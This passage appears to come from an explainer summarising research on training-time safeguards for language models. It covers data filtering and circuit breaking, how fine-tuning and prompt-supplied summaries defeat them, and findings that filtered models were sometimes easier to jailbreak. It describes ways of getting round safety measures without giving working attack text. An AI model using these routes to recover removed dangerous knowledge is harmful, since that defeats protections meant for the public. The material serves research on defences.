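Circuit breaking, by contrast, was easy to undo by further training, but it stopped models from answering even when the summary was in the prompt. The two methods therefore work well together, and models with both were the most resistant overall. However, none of the protected models resisted further training combined with summaries in the prompt.

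This matters for agents because a search tool can bring the missing text into the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that such tools limit what any safeguard in training can guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues add that the model gives an attacker less help in this case, since a person who can search for the information could read it without the model. The model still helps if it can explain text that the attacker finds hard to understand.

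A company that runs its own model could turn this weakness into a safeguard. It could leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights, keep it in a separate database, and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. An ordinary access rule would then protect the knowledge, without anyone having to judge each prompt.

Filtering has been less successful with general tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and sometimes got models that were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such group of models and found that filtering didn't consistently help them resist further training either. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not for behaviour such as insulting people, which requires no particular facts. If they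 are right, filtering could not remove the ability to follow whatever text is in the prompt, because a model learns that from nearly all its training data.
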